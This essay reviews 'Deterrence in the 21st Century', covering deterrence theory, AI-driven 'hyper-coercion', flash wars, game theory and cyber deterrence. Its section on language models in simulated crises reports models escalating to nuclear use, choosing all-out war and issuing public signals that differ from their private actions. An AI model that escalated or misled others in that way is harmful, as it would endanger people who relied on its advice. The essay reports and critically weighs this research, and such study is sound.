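# Artificial intelligence, cyber and emerging technology in Osinga and Sweijs's "Deterrence in the 21st Century"

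## The book and the ideas of deterrence it starts from

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by convincing it that it can expect to lose more than it gains. It has dominated Western strategic thought for some seventy years, first as the main reason for keeping nuclear weapons and later as a response to conventional war, terrorism and cyberattacks. Frans Osinga and Tim Sweijs's *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (2021) is an open-access collection of 26 chapters on how well the idea applies today. Three of the chapters deal directly with artificial intelligence (AI), algorithms and cyber operations.

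The book is the 2020 issue of NL ARMS, the annual review of military studies of the Netherlands Defence Academy. Osinga, an air commodore and former F-16 pilot, chairs the academy's War Studies Department. Sweijs is a research fellow there and directs research at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank. The authors discussed their drafts at a workshop in Breda Castle from 9 to 11 February 2020. The publisher's page for *NL ARMS Netherlands Annual Review of Military Studies 2020* (2021) dates the e-book to 3 December 2020, although the copyright year is 2021. Some of the material is older. The chapter on basic concepts is a lightly revised RAND Corporation paper from 2018, and the Carnegie Moscow Center first published the one on nuclear stability in March 2019.

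Osinga and Sweijs start from two articles. In 2012 the political scientist Patrick Morgan judged deterrence "less central and salient" than before, because the leading powers were getting along. Two years later Russia annexed Crimea. The other article, by Jeffrey Knopf in 2010, sorted deterrence research since 1945 into four waves, each with its own problem and methods. The editors ask whether a fifth wave is now forming.

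### What deterrence means

In the opening chapter, Lawrence Freedman, a professor of war studies at King's College London, defines deterrence as A persuading B not to take a specified step because the likely costs will exceed whatever B hopes to gain. Success depends on what B believes, so a sincere threat can fail and a bluff can work. Freedman traces the idea to criminology. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham supposed that criminals were rational enough to calculate when punishment would outweigh the benefits of crime.

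Compellence means persuading an adversary to stop or change something it is already doing. Coercion covers both deterrence and compellence. Which of the two applies can change during a crisis. Freedman points out that if B has already seized the ground, A has nothing left to deter, and B may now be deterring A from taking it back.

A can try to deter B by changing either what B expects to gain from attacking or what it expects to lose. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, for instance by stationing enough troops on the border to stop an invasion. Deterrence by punishment means threatening a response, such as severe sanctions or nuclear escalation, that would hurt B even if its attack succeeded. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, a US research institute, writes in the second chapter that most classic studies judge denial the more reliable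 of the two. Troops in the path of an invasion show that the defender values the place. A defender who threatens punishment must still decide later whether to carry it out, and an attacker may guess that fear of retaliation will stop the defender from doing so. Mazarr mentions only in a footnote that denial has a weakness too, since an attacker can also see when the troops are too few.

Doubts about punishment grow when a state threatens it on behalf of another state, a practice strategists call extended deterrence. Throughout the Cold War, they argued over whether the United States would "sacrifice New York for Paris". Even the North Atlantic Treaty does not settle that question, since Article 5 commits each ally only to "such action as it deems necessary".

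Morgan also distinguished between general and immediate deterrence. General deterrence is the long-term effort to discourage attack when none is in prospect, while immediate deterrence is the attempt to stop a particular attack that looks imminent. The United States practised general deterrence in Western Europe for decades, and immediate deterrence whenever it feared a Soviet move on Berlin. Freedman considers general deterrence the real success because the rival stops thinking of aggression as a serious option.

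It is also the kind that researchers find hardest to study. When B does nothing, the threat may have deterred it, or B may never have intended to act. Much of the empirical literature is therefore about crises, when deterrence was by definition barely working. The same problem applies to any claim that a new technology strengthens or weakens deterrence, because successful deterrence leaves no event to observe.

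### A threat that works, and how it fails

Suppose B wants a town across a river. A announces that if B's troops cross, A's aircraft will destroy B's only oil refinery. B's leaders hear the announcement, know that A has the aircraft, and value the refinery more than the town, so they keep their troops where they are. A's announcement is signalling, the communication of capability and intent by words or actions. The threat is credible because B's leaders believe that A can and will carry it out.

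The threat would fail if any one of three things changed. B's leaders might be busy with an attempted coup, receive the announcement as one item among fifty, and cross without knowing about the threat. They might hear it but not believe it, because they expect A to hold back for fear that B would bomb A's refineries in return. Or they might believe it and cross anyway, because they expect to lose power if they come home without the town and would rather lose the refinery.

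Mazarr's three conditions for success are similar, and he puts the attacker's motivation first. Deterring a state is easy when it has little reason to attack, and may be almost impossible when it believes it faces ruin. His standard case is Japan in 1941, whose leaders went to war with a stronger country because the alternatives looked worse to them. The example adds to Freedman's definition by showing that B compares an attack with its other options, so if peace looks intolerable, even the prospect of heavy losses may not deter it.

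The second condition is clarity about what the defender wants to prevent and how it will respond. Mazarr's examples of failure are Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990, where the United States was unclear enough that two determined aggressors could convince themselves they would get away with attacking. The third condition is that the attacker must believe the defender has both the capability and the will to respond. According to Mazarr, the United States met all three conditions in Europe during the Cold War and in Korea after 1953, and deterrence generally held.

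These conditions are hard to separate. Mazarr uses Iraq in 1990 as an example of both a state that felt close to collapse and a state that received no clear warning. If Iraq did feel close to collapse, a clearer warning might have changed nothing. It is unclear from this case which condition mattered more, and the same is true of many other cases in this literature.

Clarity also has drawbacks. A government that makes an explicit threat must plan and pay for the forces to carry it out, and it may damage relations with a rival that never meant to attack. Worse, B may read A's aircraft as the start of an attack on B. Mazarr therefore wants threats to come with reassurance. He draws on Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much to found the field, who argued that the adversary must believe the pain depends on its own behaviour. If A seems determined to bomb the refinery whatever happens, B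 gains nothing by staying on its own bank.

Mazarr rejects two common shortcuts for judging whether a threat will work. The first is counting the forces on the spot. The Soviet Union could have seized Norway at almost any time in the Cold War but never tried. American troops in Europe were too few to stop a full Soviet attack, but they helped to deter one by ruling out a quick and easy victory. The second is looking at national reputation. Much US policy in the Cold War rested on the belief that backing down anywhere would invite challenges everywhere. Later studies found that leaders mostly ask whether a defender would fight over the particular issue at stake, though a recent retreat in front of the same adversary may also matter.

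Freedman writes that deterrence works best when the defending state has unambiguous red lines, established over time and tied to its vital interests. The state should back those lines with clear and credible messages, and reinforce the messages with known capabilities. He expects worse results when a government has to put a threat together in a hurry for a one-off situation. The Cold War "flattered deterrence", in his phrase, because Europe had no obvious flashpoint once the superpowers had settled Berlin. Cyber weapons and AI fit Freedman's conditions badly, if only because states tend to keep such capabilities secret.

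### Stability between nuclear rivals

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals, especially nuclear ones, have little incentive to strike first. In the mid-1950s RAND analysts showed that two huge arsenals might not produce it by themselves, as many people had assumed early in the thermonuclear age. A well-designed surprise attack on the other side's nuclear weapons could leave it unable to retaliate. Each side would then have reason to shoot first in a crisis and to fear that the other was about to.

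The remedy was a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Ballistic missile submarines eventually provided it, because an attacker could not easily destroy them. Arms control agreements then reinforced a situation in which neither superpower could win, which strategists called mutual assured destruction.

Freedman writes that it is hard to describe a chain of events that ends in a rational decision to start a nuclear war, but that nobody could rule one out once heavy fighting had begun. The mere existence of usable weapons therefore made leaders careful, even without a specific threat. The same uncertainty frightened people for good reason, since a rogue order or a faulty early-warning system might set off a war that nobody had chosen. In the 1950s and 1960s, long before anyone saw software as a possible cause, people already worried about inadvertent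 escalation, in which a conflict grows in a way that neither side intended. Since the 1970s, planners have also feared an attack on command and control that would leave many of the weapons intact but nobody able to order their use.

### Five waves of research

In the final chapter, Osinga and Sweijs extend Knopf's four waves to five and set them out in a table, condensed below.

| Wave | Central question | Main features |
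|---|---|---|
| First (1940s) | What does the atomic bomb do to international stability? | Exploratory; nuclear weapons; great powers |
| Second (1950s–1960s) | How can a state defend itself and pursue limited aims while controlling the horrors of nuclear war? | Deduction and game theory; unitary, rational actors |
| Third (1970s–1980s) | What is the right balance between conventional and nuclear forces? | Historical cases, statistics, psychology of decisions |
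| Fourth (1990s–2000s) | How can states deter non-state actors and rogue leaders? | Terrorism studies, peace operations, coercive diplomacy |
| Fifth (2010 onwards) | What does deterrence of "composite challenges" look like? | Many actors; military and civilian domains; new technologies |

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. The chapter's table places it in the second wave, but in the running text the editors attribute game-theoretic models to the first wave, and case studies and large statistical comparisons to the second. The preface, which follows Knopf, matches the table, with game theory in the second wave and cases and statistics in the third. The running text seems to be off by one wave, so the table is the safer guide.

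The division into waves is loose. The editors say that the first four reflect partly the strategic problems of the day and partly the methods then in fashion, so some waves are defined by subject and others by method. The fifth is distinguished mainly by its breadth, since it covers all kinds of actors and domains, in and outside war, and draws on fields as different as criminology and cognitive science. The editors consider in their conclusion whether the evidence shows a wave of theory or only a longer list of topics.

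### Where technology comes in

Chapters 20, 21 and 22 are the core chapters on technology. Stefan Soesanto and Max Smeets, both at ETH Zurich, survey thirty years of debate about deterring cyberattacks and about using cyber means to deter. Alex Wilner and Casey Babb of Carleton University in Ottawa ask how AI might affect military deterrence and coercion. Roy Lindelauf, a mathematician at TU Delft and the Defence Academy, defends game theory as an aid to thinking about nuclear deterrence and expects algorithms to play a growing part in it.

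Technology comes up in part elsewhere:

- In Chapter 5 Alexey Arbatov, a Russian arms control specialist, considers what cyber, space and hypersonic weapons do to nuclear stability. The editors' conclusion also credits him with discussing AI in nuclear command and control, but his chapter does not cover AI.
- In Chapter 8 Sweijs and Samuel Zilincik review the work on cross-domain deterrence, in which a state answers a threat of one kind, say a cyberattack, with means of another, say sanctions.
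- In Chapter 10 Dean Cheng describes Chinese ideas of deterrence in space and in the information domain. The Chinese term *weishe* covers compellence as well as deterrence, so a Western reader who translates it simply as "deterrence" will misread it.
- In Chapter 25 Paul Ducheine and Peter Pijpers set out the legal grounds on which a state may respond to hostile acts, including those in cyberspace.

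In the preface, Osinga and Sweijs warn that the discussion of AI takes place largely in an "empirical vacuum", even more than the discussion of cyber deterrence does, because the technology was still immature. They include the AI chapter because many analysts expected AI to have a major effect on international stability, but that expectation is not evidence of what the effect will be. Wilner and Babb likewise call their chapter "an exercise in structured speculation". In its announcement of *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, HCSS expressed more certainty than the preface does, presenting it as fact that sensors and algorithms "are undermining" mutual assured destruction.

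The chapters also describe the technology of 2020, before general-purpose language models were in wide use. The AI in them is mostly software that sifts intelligence, steers drones and missiles, recognises faces or forges video. When the authors call AI immature or its military use uncertain, they are describing AI as it was then. Their reasoning about what an adversary must notice, believe and fear for deterrence to work depends much less on the date.

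## How speed and automation could prevent or cause a war

Wilner and Babb expect AI to shorten the time between collecting intelligence and acting on it. They think a state could use that speed to deter attacks, but that the same speed could also start a war neither side wants.

### Hyper-coercion step by step

In the earlier example, state B wants a town across a river and state A wants to keep B out. A collects far more satellite images, intercepted messages and shipping records than its analysts can read. Software sorts through them and finds connections that a person would miss or notice too late. Wilner and Babb borrow the word "hyperwar" for fighting in which software sifts data "in near real time" and commanders get more options sooner.

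Wilner and Babb coined the term "hyper-coercion" for the possible use of AI to foresee and forestall an adversary's next move. Suppose state A's software compares state B's current behavior with its past behavior and predicts that B's troops will cross at the northern bridge within two days. A sends troops to the bridge, and B sees them and calls off the attack. If this happens often enough, B's leaders come to assume that A will anticipate whatever they try, and they stop planning attacks. The result would resemble general deterrence. Wilner and Babb expect prediction of this quality only in the long term. Before then, they expect commanders to hand some tasks, including targeting, to machines when time is short.

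The early steps are much more plausible than the later ones. Software already sorts intelligence. Predicting an attack is harder, because wars between any two states are rare, so the software has few past cases to learn from. B will also change its habits once it knows that A is studying them. And B has to believe that A's software works, but A can hardly show it to B.

Another problem is that responding in advance could mean either moving troops to the bridge or bombing B's troops before they reach it, and Wilner and Babb do not distinguish between the two. If the prediction is wrong, moving troops wastes some of A's fuel, while bombing starts the war that A wanted to prevent.

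The closest thing to evidence in their chapter comes from policing. In the Chinese city of Jinan, cameras with facial recognition identified jaywalkers, roadside screens could display their details, and jaywalking fell by 90%. But governments considering war are rarely in the position of pedestrians, who cross the road every day, soon learn that the cameras work, and lose little by waiting for the light.

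### How the same speed could start a war

Wilner and Babb draw on workshops that RAND held in 2017 to imagine a state that seems able to find and target all of another state's nuclear launchers. They call such tracking infeasible at the time of writing but possible later. The vulnerable state might fire its weapons early in a crisis rather than lose them, or build many more so that some would survive. It might do so even if the tracking did not work, as long as it believed that it did.

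Arbatov's figures suggest how far the United States and Russia were from that point. In the models he cites, an attack by either side could destroy at most half of the other's strategic forces, and the attacker would use 20% more weapons than it destroyed. If each side began with 100 weapons, the attacker would use 60 to destroy 50, leaving it with 40 against the victim's 50. This is presumably due in large part to missiles at sea and on mobile launchers, which made up 60–70% of the two arsenals and which better tracking would expose. A state with only a few dozen launchers has a much smaller margin, so the danger is probably greater there.

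Wilner and Babb also fear a "flash war", analogous to the 2010 "flash crash", when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in one afternoon. Automated trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second, contributed to the crash. In a flash war, one side's automated system reacts to a glitch, the other side's system reacts to that, and the fighting spreads before anyone can step in. Their main example is a 2018 piece of fiction by Matthew Price and colleagues, in which AI sets off a two-hour war between the United States and China in about 2024.

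The trading programs could do so much damage because their owners let them trade without human approval. A flash war would likewise require governments to let machines fire without human approval. In 2020 governments had done this only in limited cases. Most armed drones still needed a person to approve their strikes. Some ships and bases had defences that fired at incoming missiles automatically, though a person could intervene. Israel's Harpy drone went further, circling over an area and attacking radars that no person had selected. Two such systems could start shooting at each other by mistake, but a war would follow only if governments then ordered one or had already delegated many more decisions to machines. The danger therefore depends on how much people delegate as well as on how fast the machines are.

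The third worry is that the information machines gather will soon be out of date. Suppose A's software locates B's mobile missiles. B's software detects the tracking and alerts the crews to move, so A can use the information for perhaps an hour. A's commanders must act within that time or lose the chance, and B's commanders, who know this, have reason to hurry too. Wilner and Babb conclude that striking first, and fast, may come to look like the best choice. But a first strike would look best only if it could achieve something. Knowing where B's mobile missiles are gives A little reason to attack if B's submarines can still retaliate. The argument is strongest for conventional war, and for nuclear states whose launchers are already vulnerable.

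### Less time to check a warning

Arbatov raises similar fears without mentioning AI. In October 2018 Vladimir Putin described Russia's policy as launch-on-warning, which means firing once Russia detects incoming missiles, before they land. Satellites detect the launch, then ground radars track the missiles and help predict where they will land.

New weapons could break this sequence. Hypersonic weapons would prevent the radars from establishing the missiles' path in time. Leaders would then have to decide based on the satellite signal alone, and Arbatov notes that the satellites periodically give false alarms. Space weapons and cyberattacks could disable the warning system or make it report an attack that is not happening. US medium-range missiles in Europe or Asia might arrive too quickly for Russia to launch on warning, and Arbatov thinks this might push it towards a policy of striking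 first.

Arbatov attributes the time pressure mainly to the weapons and the plans for using them. Leaders must launch missiles in fixed silos before an attack arrives, but they can wait to launch those on submarines at sea and mobile launchers. He therefore wants both sides to give up launch-on-warning, ban cyberattacks on each other's strategic command systems and agree to a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons. Faster software might help leaders check an alarm, but it would not remove their reason for deciding in minutes. Arbatov argues that nuclear deterrence supports peace only when combined with arms control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that arms control agreements built over decades have collapsed.

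### Lindelauf's case for game theory

Lindelauf worries more about the people in charge than about fast machines. Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he argues that humans consistently make poor decisions under uncertainty and that nuclear deterrence needs protection from their mistakes. In game theory, an analyst must write down who the players are, what each can do and how each values the possible outcomes, and can then calculate the best choices.

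He concedes that the usual models fail to explain how deterrence has worked in practice, but argues that game theory is meant to prescribe what a decision maker ought to do, not to describe what people do. He also expects autonomous systems to run on algorithms that use game theory, so strategists will need to understand it.

His worked example is a police patrol. Smugglers drop drugs at one of two sites, and a shipment at site A is twice as large as one at site B. The police can watch only one site at a time. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, and the table gives the kilograms the police seize.

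| | Smugglers use A | Smugglers use B |
|---|---|---|
| Police watch A | 2 | 0 |
| Police watch B | 0 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the police watch A. They can expect to seize 2*p* if the smugglers use A, and 1 − *p* if the smugglers use B. The smugglers will pick whichever is smaller, so the police do best by making the two equal:

2*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/3.

The police should watch A one time in three, at random, and can expect to seize 2/3 of a kilogram per round. Lindelauf suggests rolling a die to choose the site. The police should watch A less often, even though it is the richer site, because the smugglers have more to lose there and tend to avoid it. If the police split their time equally, the smugglers would always use B and the police would seize only half a kilogram per round. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its plan alone, the smugglers also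 use A one time in three.

Lindelauf sees three nuclear uses for this kind of reasoning:

- **Targeting support.** Software could detect and track enemy launchers and rank targets. One tool for ranking them is the Shapley value, a formula that measures how much each member contributes to what a group achieves.
- **Autonomous systems.** Russia's nuclear-powered underwater drone is meant to operate for long periods without a crew. Such machines could learn by trial and error how to act around other machines, with game theory as the framework.
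- **Protecting infrastructure.** Game theory could help to allocate scarce defences, and to study attackers who feed false data to the software that runs nuclear facilities.

The first use conflicts with Wilner and Babb's warning, because software that tracks launchers well enough to target them might frighten a state into firing early. An algorithm that improves one side's targeting could therefore make both sides less safe. Lindelauf does not discuss this effect, although he wants his methods to support stability.

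### A good answer to the wrong game

Wilner and Babb agree that people judge risk badly under pressure, but they worry about using AI to compensate. Deterrence depends on understanding the adversary's mind and motives, and they expect leaders who are short of time to rely on "opaque computations" instead. Slovic and Lin (2026) go further in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, arguing that current AI could amplify human blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis.

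The two chapters are partly about different software. Lindelauf recommends both written-out games, such as the patrol game, and systems that learn their behaviour by trial and error. His case for explicit reasoning supports the games much better, because anyone can read the patrol game's payoffs and check the sum, which nobody can do with a trained system.

Even a game that everyone can read and that has correct arithmetic may lead to bad advice if it assumes the wrong goal. The patrol example counts only what the police seize. Suppose the smugglers care instead about how much reaches the island. If the police watch A one time in three, the smugglers should use A every time, and an average of 4/3 of a kilogram gets through per round. The police still seize an average of 2/3 of a kilogram, as the model predicted, so they cannot detect the mistake from their seizure totals. To keep drugs off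 the island, they should watch A two times in three, which would cut the average amount getting through to 2/3 of a kilogram.

Lindelauf discusses a standard model of deterrence in which a challenger decides whether to upset the status quo and a defender decides whether to resist. If both regard war as the worst outcome, the defender gives in, so the challenger goes ahead. The model therefore implies that nuclear parity cannot keep the peace, contrary to what many theorists believe. Lindelauf replies that a modeller can fix this by changing the payoffs. That may be a fair defence of the mathematics, but the result then depends on which payoffs the modeller chooses, and nobody can measure how much a foreign government wants a town.

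Nuclear rivalry also differs from the patrol game in that both sides can lose everything. In the patrol game, one side's loss is the other's gain, and the police can expect their 2/3 of a kilogram whatever the smugglers do. Lindelauf discusses the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver should swerve if the other will not, and keep going if the other will, so an algorithm needs a description of how the other driver actually behaves to give useful advice. Lindelauf's distinction between prescribing and describing does not remove this need, and Wilner and Babb expect machines to get such descriptions wrong.

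A badly specified game can still be useful if officials change the assumptions to see which ones alter the answer. That takes time, and in a crisis they may see only the recommendation.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in crisis, over 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

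Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a nuclear-level action, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time, and no model chose a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

The forecasts matter most for hyper-coercion. The models predicted one another fairly well in games without a deadline but could be badly wrong in games with one. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other two models and won 75% of those with a deadline, because it became far more aggressive while its opponents still forecast restraint. Before one attack, Gemini said that GPT-5.2's false alarms might be hiding a real strike, but it still forecast only a threat. A defender that relied on such forecasts would have been surprised by the attack.

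The rules help explain why the models escalated so much. Territory generally went to whichever side had chosen the more extreme action, and enough territory won the game. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of what these models would recommend in a real crisis, and may largely reflect sensible play in a game that rewards escalation. The evidence for the effect of deadlines is more convincing, since the basic rules stayed the same, but Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The sample is also small, and newer models have replaced all three.

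*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger and simpler test. The team, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8–23% of answers, depending on the model.

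The gap between 2% and 95% is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, a little under half of the games would include it. The scoring rules and the back-and-forth of a long crisis may account for much of the remaining gap.

The models also often gave inconsistent answers, which matters more for Lindelauf's hope of offsetting human bias. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in a new order each time, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of prompts. On 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States,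 though the researchers caution that this may reflect real differences between the countries' strategies.

The test's multiple-choice questions offered no way to negotiate privately or ask for more information. The researchers also didn't put the questions to people, so the results don't show whether officials would be more consistent. But an official who asked one of these models only once could easily have received advice that the model would not give if asked again.

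### Human control over nuclear use

According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said, in some form, that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If these seven states keep their word, machines will not launch their nuclear weapons without a human decision, which rules out the most extreme kind of flash war. But they have some incentive to break their word. According to Payne, experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

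The promises also don't cover the software that the person making the final decision may depend on to detect the launch, judge whether it is real and draw up the options. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. The United States is modernising its nuclear command systems, and AI could change how they process and check information and present it to leaders. This might give a president better grounds for dismissing a false alarm, but it might also make a false alarm more convincing without allowing more time to question it.

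The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) describes human launch authority as a broad political principle that states still have to turn into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues more bluntly that states have begun adding AI to nuclear systems without the safety and security frameworks to manage the consequences. It calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct a new fail-safe review.

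## Why AI and cyber threats are hard to show and to believe

In the refinery example, B's leaders know that A has aircraft because they can see them. Wilner and Babb argue that B would have far more trouble judging A's AI. A government can count a rival's tanks or estimate its economic output, but it has no comparable measure of how good the rival's software is. If B underestimates A's AI, it has less reason to hold back. A could correct the mistake by handing over a powerful algorithm, but that would give away its advantage. Wilner and Babb write that defenders will have to find "creative ways" to show what they have, but they don't suggest any. In his study of European border control, Wilner also identifies a trade-off between showing a capability and protecting it.

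A can partly avoid this problem by showing what its software does without showing the code. If the software predicts troop movements, A could tell B in advance which bridge B's troops will use. But B might attribute this to a spy or a lucky guess, and if B did believe A, it would change its habits. How much a demonstration gives away depends on the capability. A drone swarm is still dangerous after B has watched it in an exercise, but a secret way into B's computers stops working once B closes it.

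B may also overestimate A, for instance by believing that A can track all of B's nuclear launchers. Wilner and Babb cite Zachary Davis, who thinks AI could also make a state appear able to shoot down any missiles that survived its first strike. Hackers have long both benefited and suffered from being overestimated. Kevin Mitnick, whom the FBI caught in 1995, spent eight months in an isolation cell. By his account, someone had convinced the judge that he could start a nuclear war by whistling into a public telephone.

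### Thirty years of argument about cyber deterrence

The US Department of Defense ran into these problems in the 1990s. At first, officials mostly equated deterring attacks on their networks with defending them better. War games persuaded them that defence alone would not deter anyone, and they turned to offensive plans such as cutting the links between an enemy's leaders and its forces. In 1995 the department asked RAND to run more games. Soesanto and Smeets recount three doubts that came out of them:

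- **Who attacked?** A state that cannot tell where an attack came from does not know whom to threaten.
- **What response is proportionate?** Decision makers had a poor understanding of the damage their own cyberattack would do, including to bystanders.
- **Who is more vulnerable?** The United States, its allies and the opponent might not have equally much to lose from an exchange of cyberattacks.

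RAND's team concluded that no cheap and simple deterrent was likely to remove the worry about future attacks. In the refinery example, all three doubts are small. B would know whose aircraft had bombed it, and A could estimate what would burn. If A shut the refinery down with malicious software instead, B might blame someone else, and the software might spread to hospitals or back to A.

Some of the later disagreement comes from the term itself. James Der Derian coined "cyber deterrence" in *Wired* in 1994 to describe how the US Army used a high-tech exercise to project an image of military dominance. Soesanto and Smeets find that it now has at least three meanings:

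- using cyber means to deter an attack of any kind;
- using any military means to deter a cyberattack;
- using cyber means to deter a cyberattack.

Most of the literature is about deterring cyberattacks, whether by cyber or other means, but what a state has to prove depends on the means it chooses. A state that threatens to answer a cyberattack with air strikes can show its aircraft, and its main difficulty is establishing who attacked. If it threatens a cyberattack in return, it must also convince the adversary that it has a capability it cannot safely show.

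Supporters of cyber deterrence usually rely on one of four mechanisms. The last column of the table shows whether each one requires the defender to identify the attacker.

| Mechanism | How it is supposed to deter | Must the defender know who attacked? |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Better security makes a break-in less likely to succeed | No |
| Punishment | The attacker expects costly retaliation | Yes |
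| Entanglement | The attacker depends on the victim, for instance through trade, and would hurt itself | No |
| Delegitimisation | Shared norms make attacks costly to a state's reputation | Usually |

Denial and entanglement avoid the problem of identifying the attacker, but both have weaknesses. Denial is more or less ordinary cybersecurity, which the Pentagon had already judged inadequate. Entanglement depends on whether economic ties prevent conflict between states, which scholars of international relations have never settled.

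Wilner and Babb use "delegitimisation" for something much less benign. They imagine Russia secretly threatening a US candidate with the release of a forged video. Russia would be using the candidate's reputation as leverage, and forgery would help because the candidate would struggle to prove that the video was fake or where it came from.

Soesanto and Smeets sort scholars into three camps. The first, which includes Dorothy Denning, holds that cyber deterrence succeeds or fails much as other deterrence does. The second thinks it might work but needs its own theory, because cyberspace differs from land, sea and air. The third considers it impossible, at least as the other two conceive it. In this third camp, Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay recommend deceiving attackers instead, while Richard Harknett and Michael Fischerkeller propose what became known as persistent engagement.

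Persistent engagement means continuously contesting adversaries in cyberspace rather than holding back and threatening to respond. Its supporters think the literature focused too much on the cyber equivalent of an armed attack, when states were mostly running long campaigns of smaller operations. US Cyber Command adopted the idea in 2018. It largely avoids the signalling problem, since disrupting an operation does not require the adversary to believe a threat beforehand. The drawback is constant friction between rivals, and the critic Jason Healey titled his article on it "Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace". Soesanto and Smeets write that European governments find the strategy too aggressive and that most of their military cyber units are too small to carry it out.

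They also see some promise in using cyber operations for compellence. Secrecy weakens a deterrent threat, but it may help with compellence because the victim of a secret operation can give in without losing face, and the attacker can often reverse the damage as a reward.

To find out whether interest in cyber deterrence was fading, Soesanto and Smeets searched JSTOR, a digital library of academic publications, for each year from 1990 to 2019. The number of results rose steeply after the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, peaked at 480 in 2016 and then fell back to its 2014 level. They admit that JSTOR also returned works in which "cyber" and "deterrence" appeared pages apart, and that it takes time to add new publications. Because of the loose matching, 480 overstates the number of works about cyber deterrence. The delay matters more for their argument because it lowers the totals for the years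 in which they see a decline. They expected those totals to rise, but not to the 2016 level.

A decline would not show which camp is right. Soesanto and Smeets blame the continuing disagreement on a lack of large datasets and thorough case studies.

### Cheaper threats are not always more convincing

Even if B believes that A's AI works, B must also believe that A would use it. Wilner and Babb expect AI to make some military threats more credible because machines can replace people on dangerous missions. A government might readily send drones on missions where it would hesitate to risk pilots' lives.

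Gartzke's reply appears only in a footnote to their chapter. He argues that if automation lowers the cost of fighting, it also makes it harder for a state to show resolve, because the state appears to have less at stake.

A simple example shows how both could be right. Suppose A wants to keep B out of the town, but B does not know whether this is worth 2 or 10 to A. A would lose 5, mostly in lives, if it struck with crewed aircraft, and 1 if it struck with drones. A would risk its pilots only if the town were worth 10, so B may doubt that threat. A would send drones in either case, so B has good reason to believe a threat to send them. If A did risk its pilots, B would learn that the town was worth 10. B would not learn the town's worth to A from a drone strike, so if B could absorb the damage and A would lose 5 by taking the next step, B might still bet that A would stop.

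So AI may make limited threats easier to believe while giving B less evidence about whether A would fight a larger war. The net effect probably depends on how much damage the machines can do without further help. Gartzke's point applies even when people make every decision, so it is separate from the effect of reduced human control that Schwartz and Horowitz studied.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

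Wilner and Babb think AI could strengthen denial by making defensive weapons faster and more accurate, and by keeping intruders out of networks more reliably.

Drone swarms may have the opposite effect. Thousands of small, cheap, disposable drones coordinated by software could overwhelm a destroyer or fighter jet that would easily beat any one of them. Michael Horowitz suggests that such drones might undermine expensive older weapons, and Michael O'Hanlon suggests that they might end the "impunity" US forces have enjoyed for decades. If nobody could stop a swarm, states would have to rely more on threatening punishment.

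Wilner and Babb are inconsistent about which effect will be stronger. They warn in the abstract that AI may favour pre-emption, and early in the chapter they cite Kenneth Payne (whom they misname Keith) for the view that AI should favour offence overall. In the later section on credibility, they present both possibilities without choosing between them. That position is more defensible, because they themselves say that swarms can defend as well as attack, so a swarm's destructive power does not automatically favour the side that starts the war. For example, A could use a swarm to sink B's boats as they cross the river (denial) or to burn B's refinery afterwards (punishment).

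### AI for sale, and the states willing to use it

Governments and their contractors developed most of the technologies that shaped deterrence in the last century, such as submarines and ballistic missiles, but companies lead in AI. In 2020, Wilner and Babb found no public evidence that any military had more sophisticated AI than firms such as Google or the Chinese company SenseTime. Horowitz argues that if companies stay ahead, the first user will soon lose its advantage because armed forces everywhere can buy the technology. The advantage would last longer if government laboratories developed the useful parts.

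Weaker states and non-state groups could benefit from commercial AI, though they might lack suitable training data. Wilner and Babb mention, as possible uses, disinformation, AI-assisted cyberattacks and, more speculatively, "doomsday" drones carrying nuclear or other unconventional weapons, which could deter a stronger country from striking first. Commercial AI could also ease the signalling problem a little, since a government that can buy the same system as its rival can test it. But the government still would not know what the rival had added or how well the rival's forces could use the system.

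Developers can also restrict access. *Glasswing* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German site about AI, reports that the AI company Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners that year through Project Glasswing to look for flaws in important software. A weaker state could not count on buying that model, although it might be able to buy a slightly older or less capable one.

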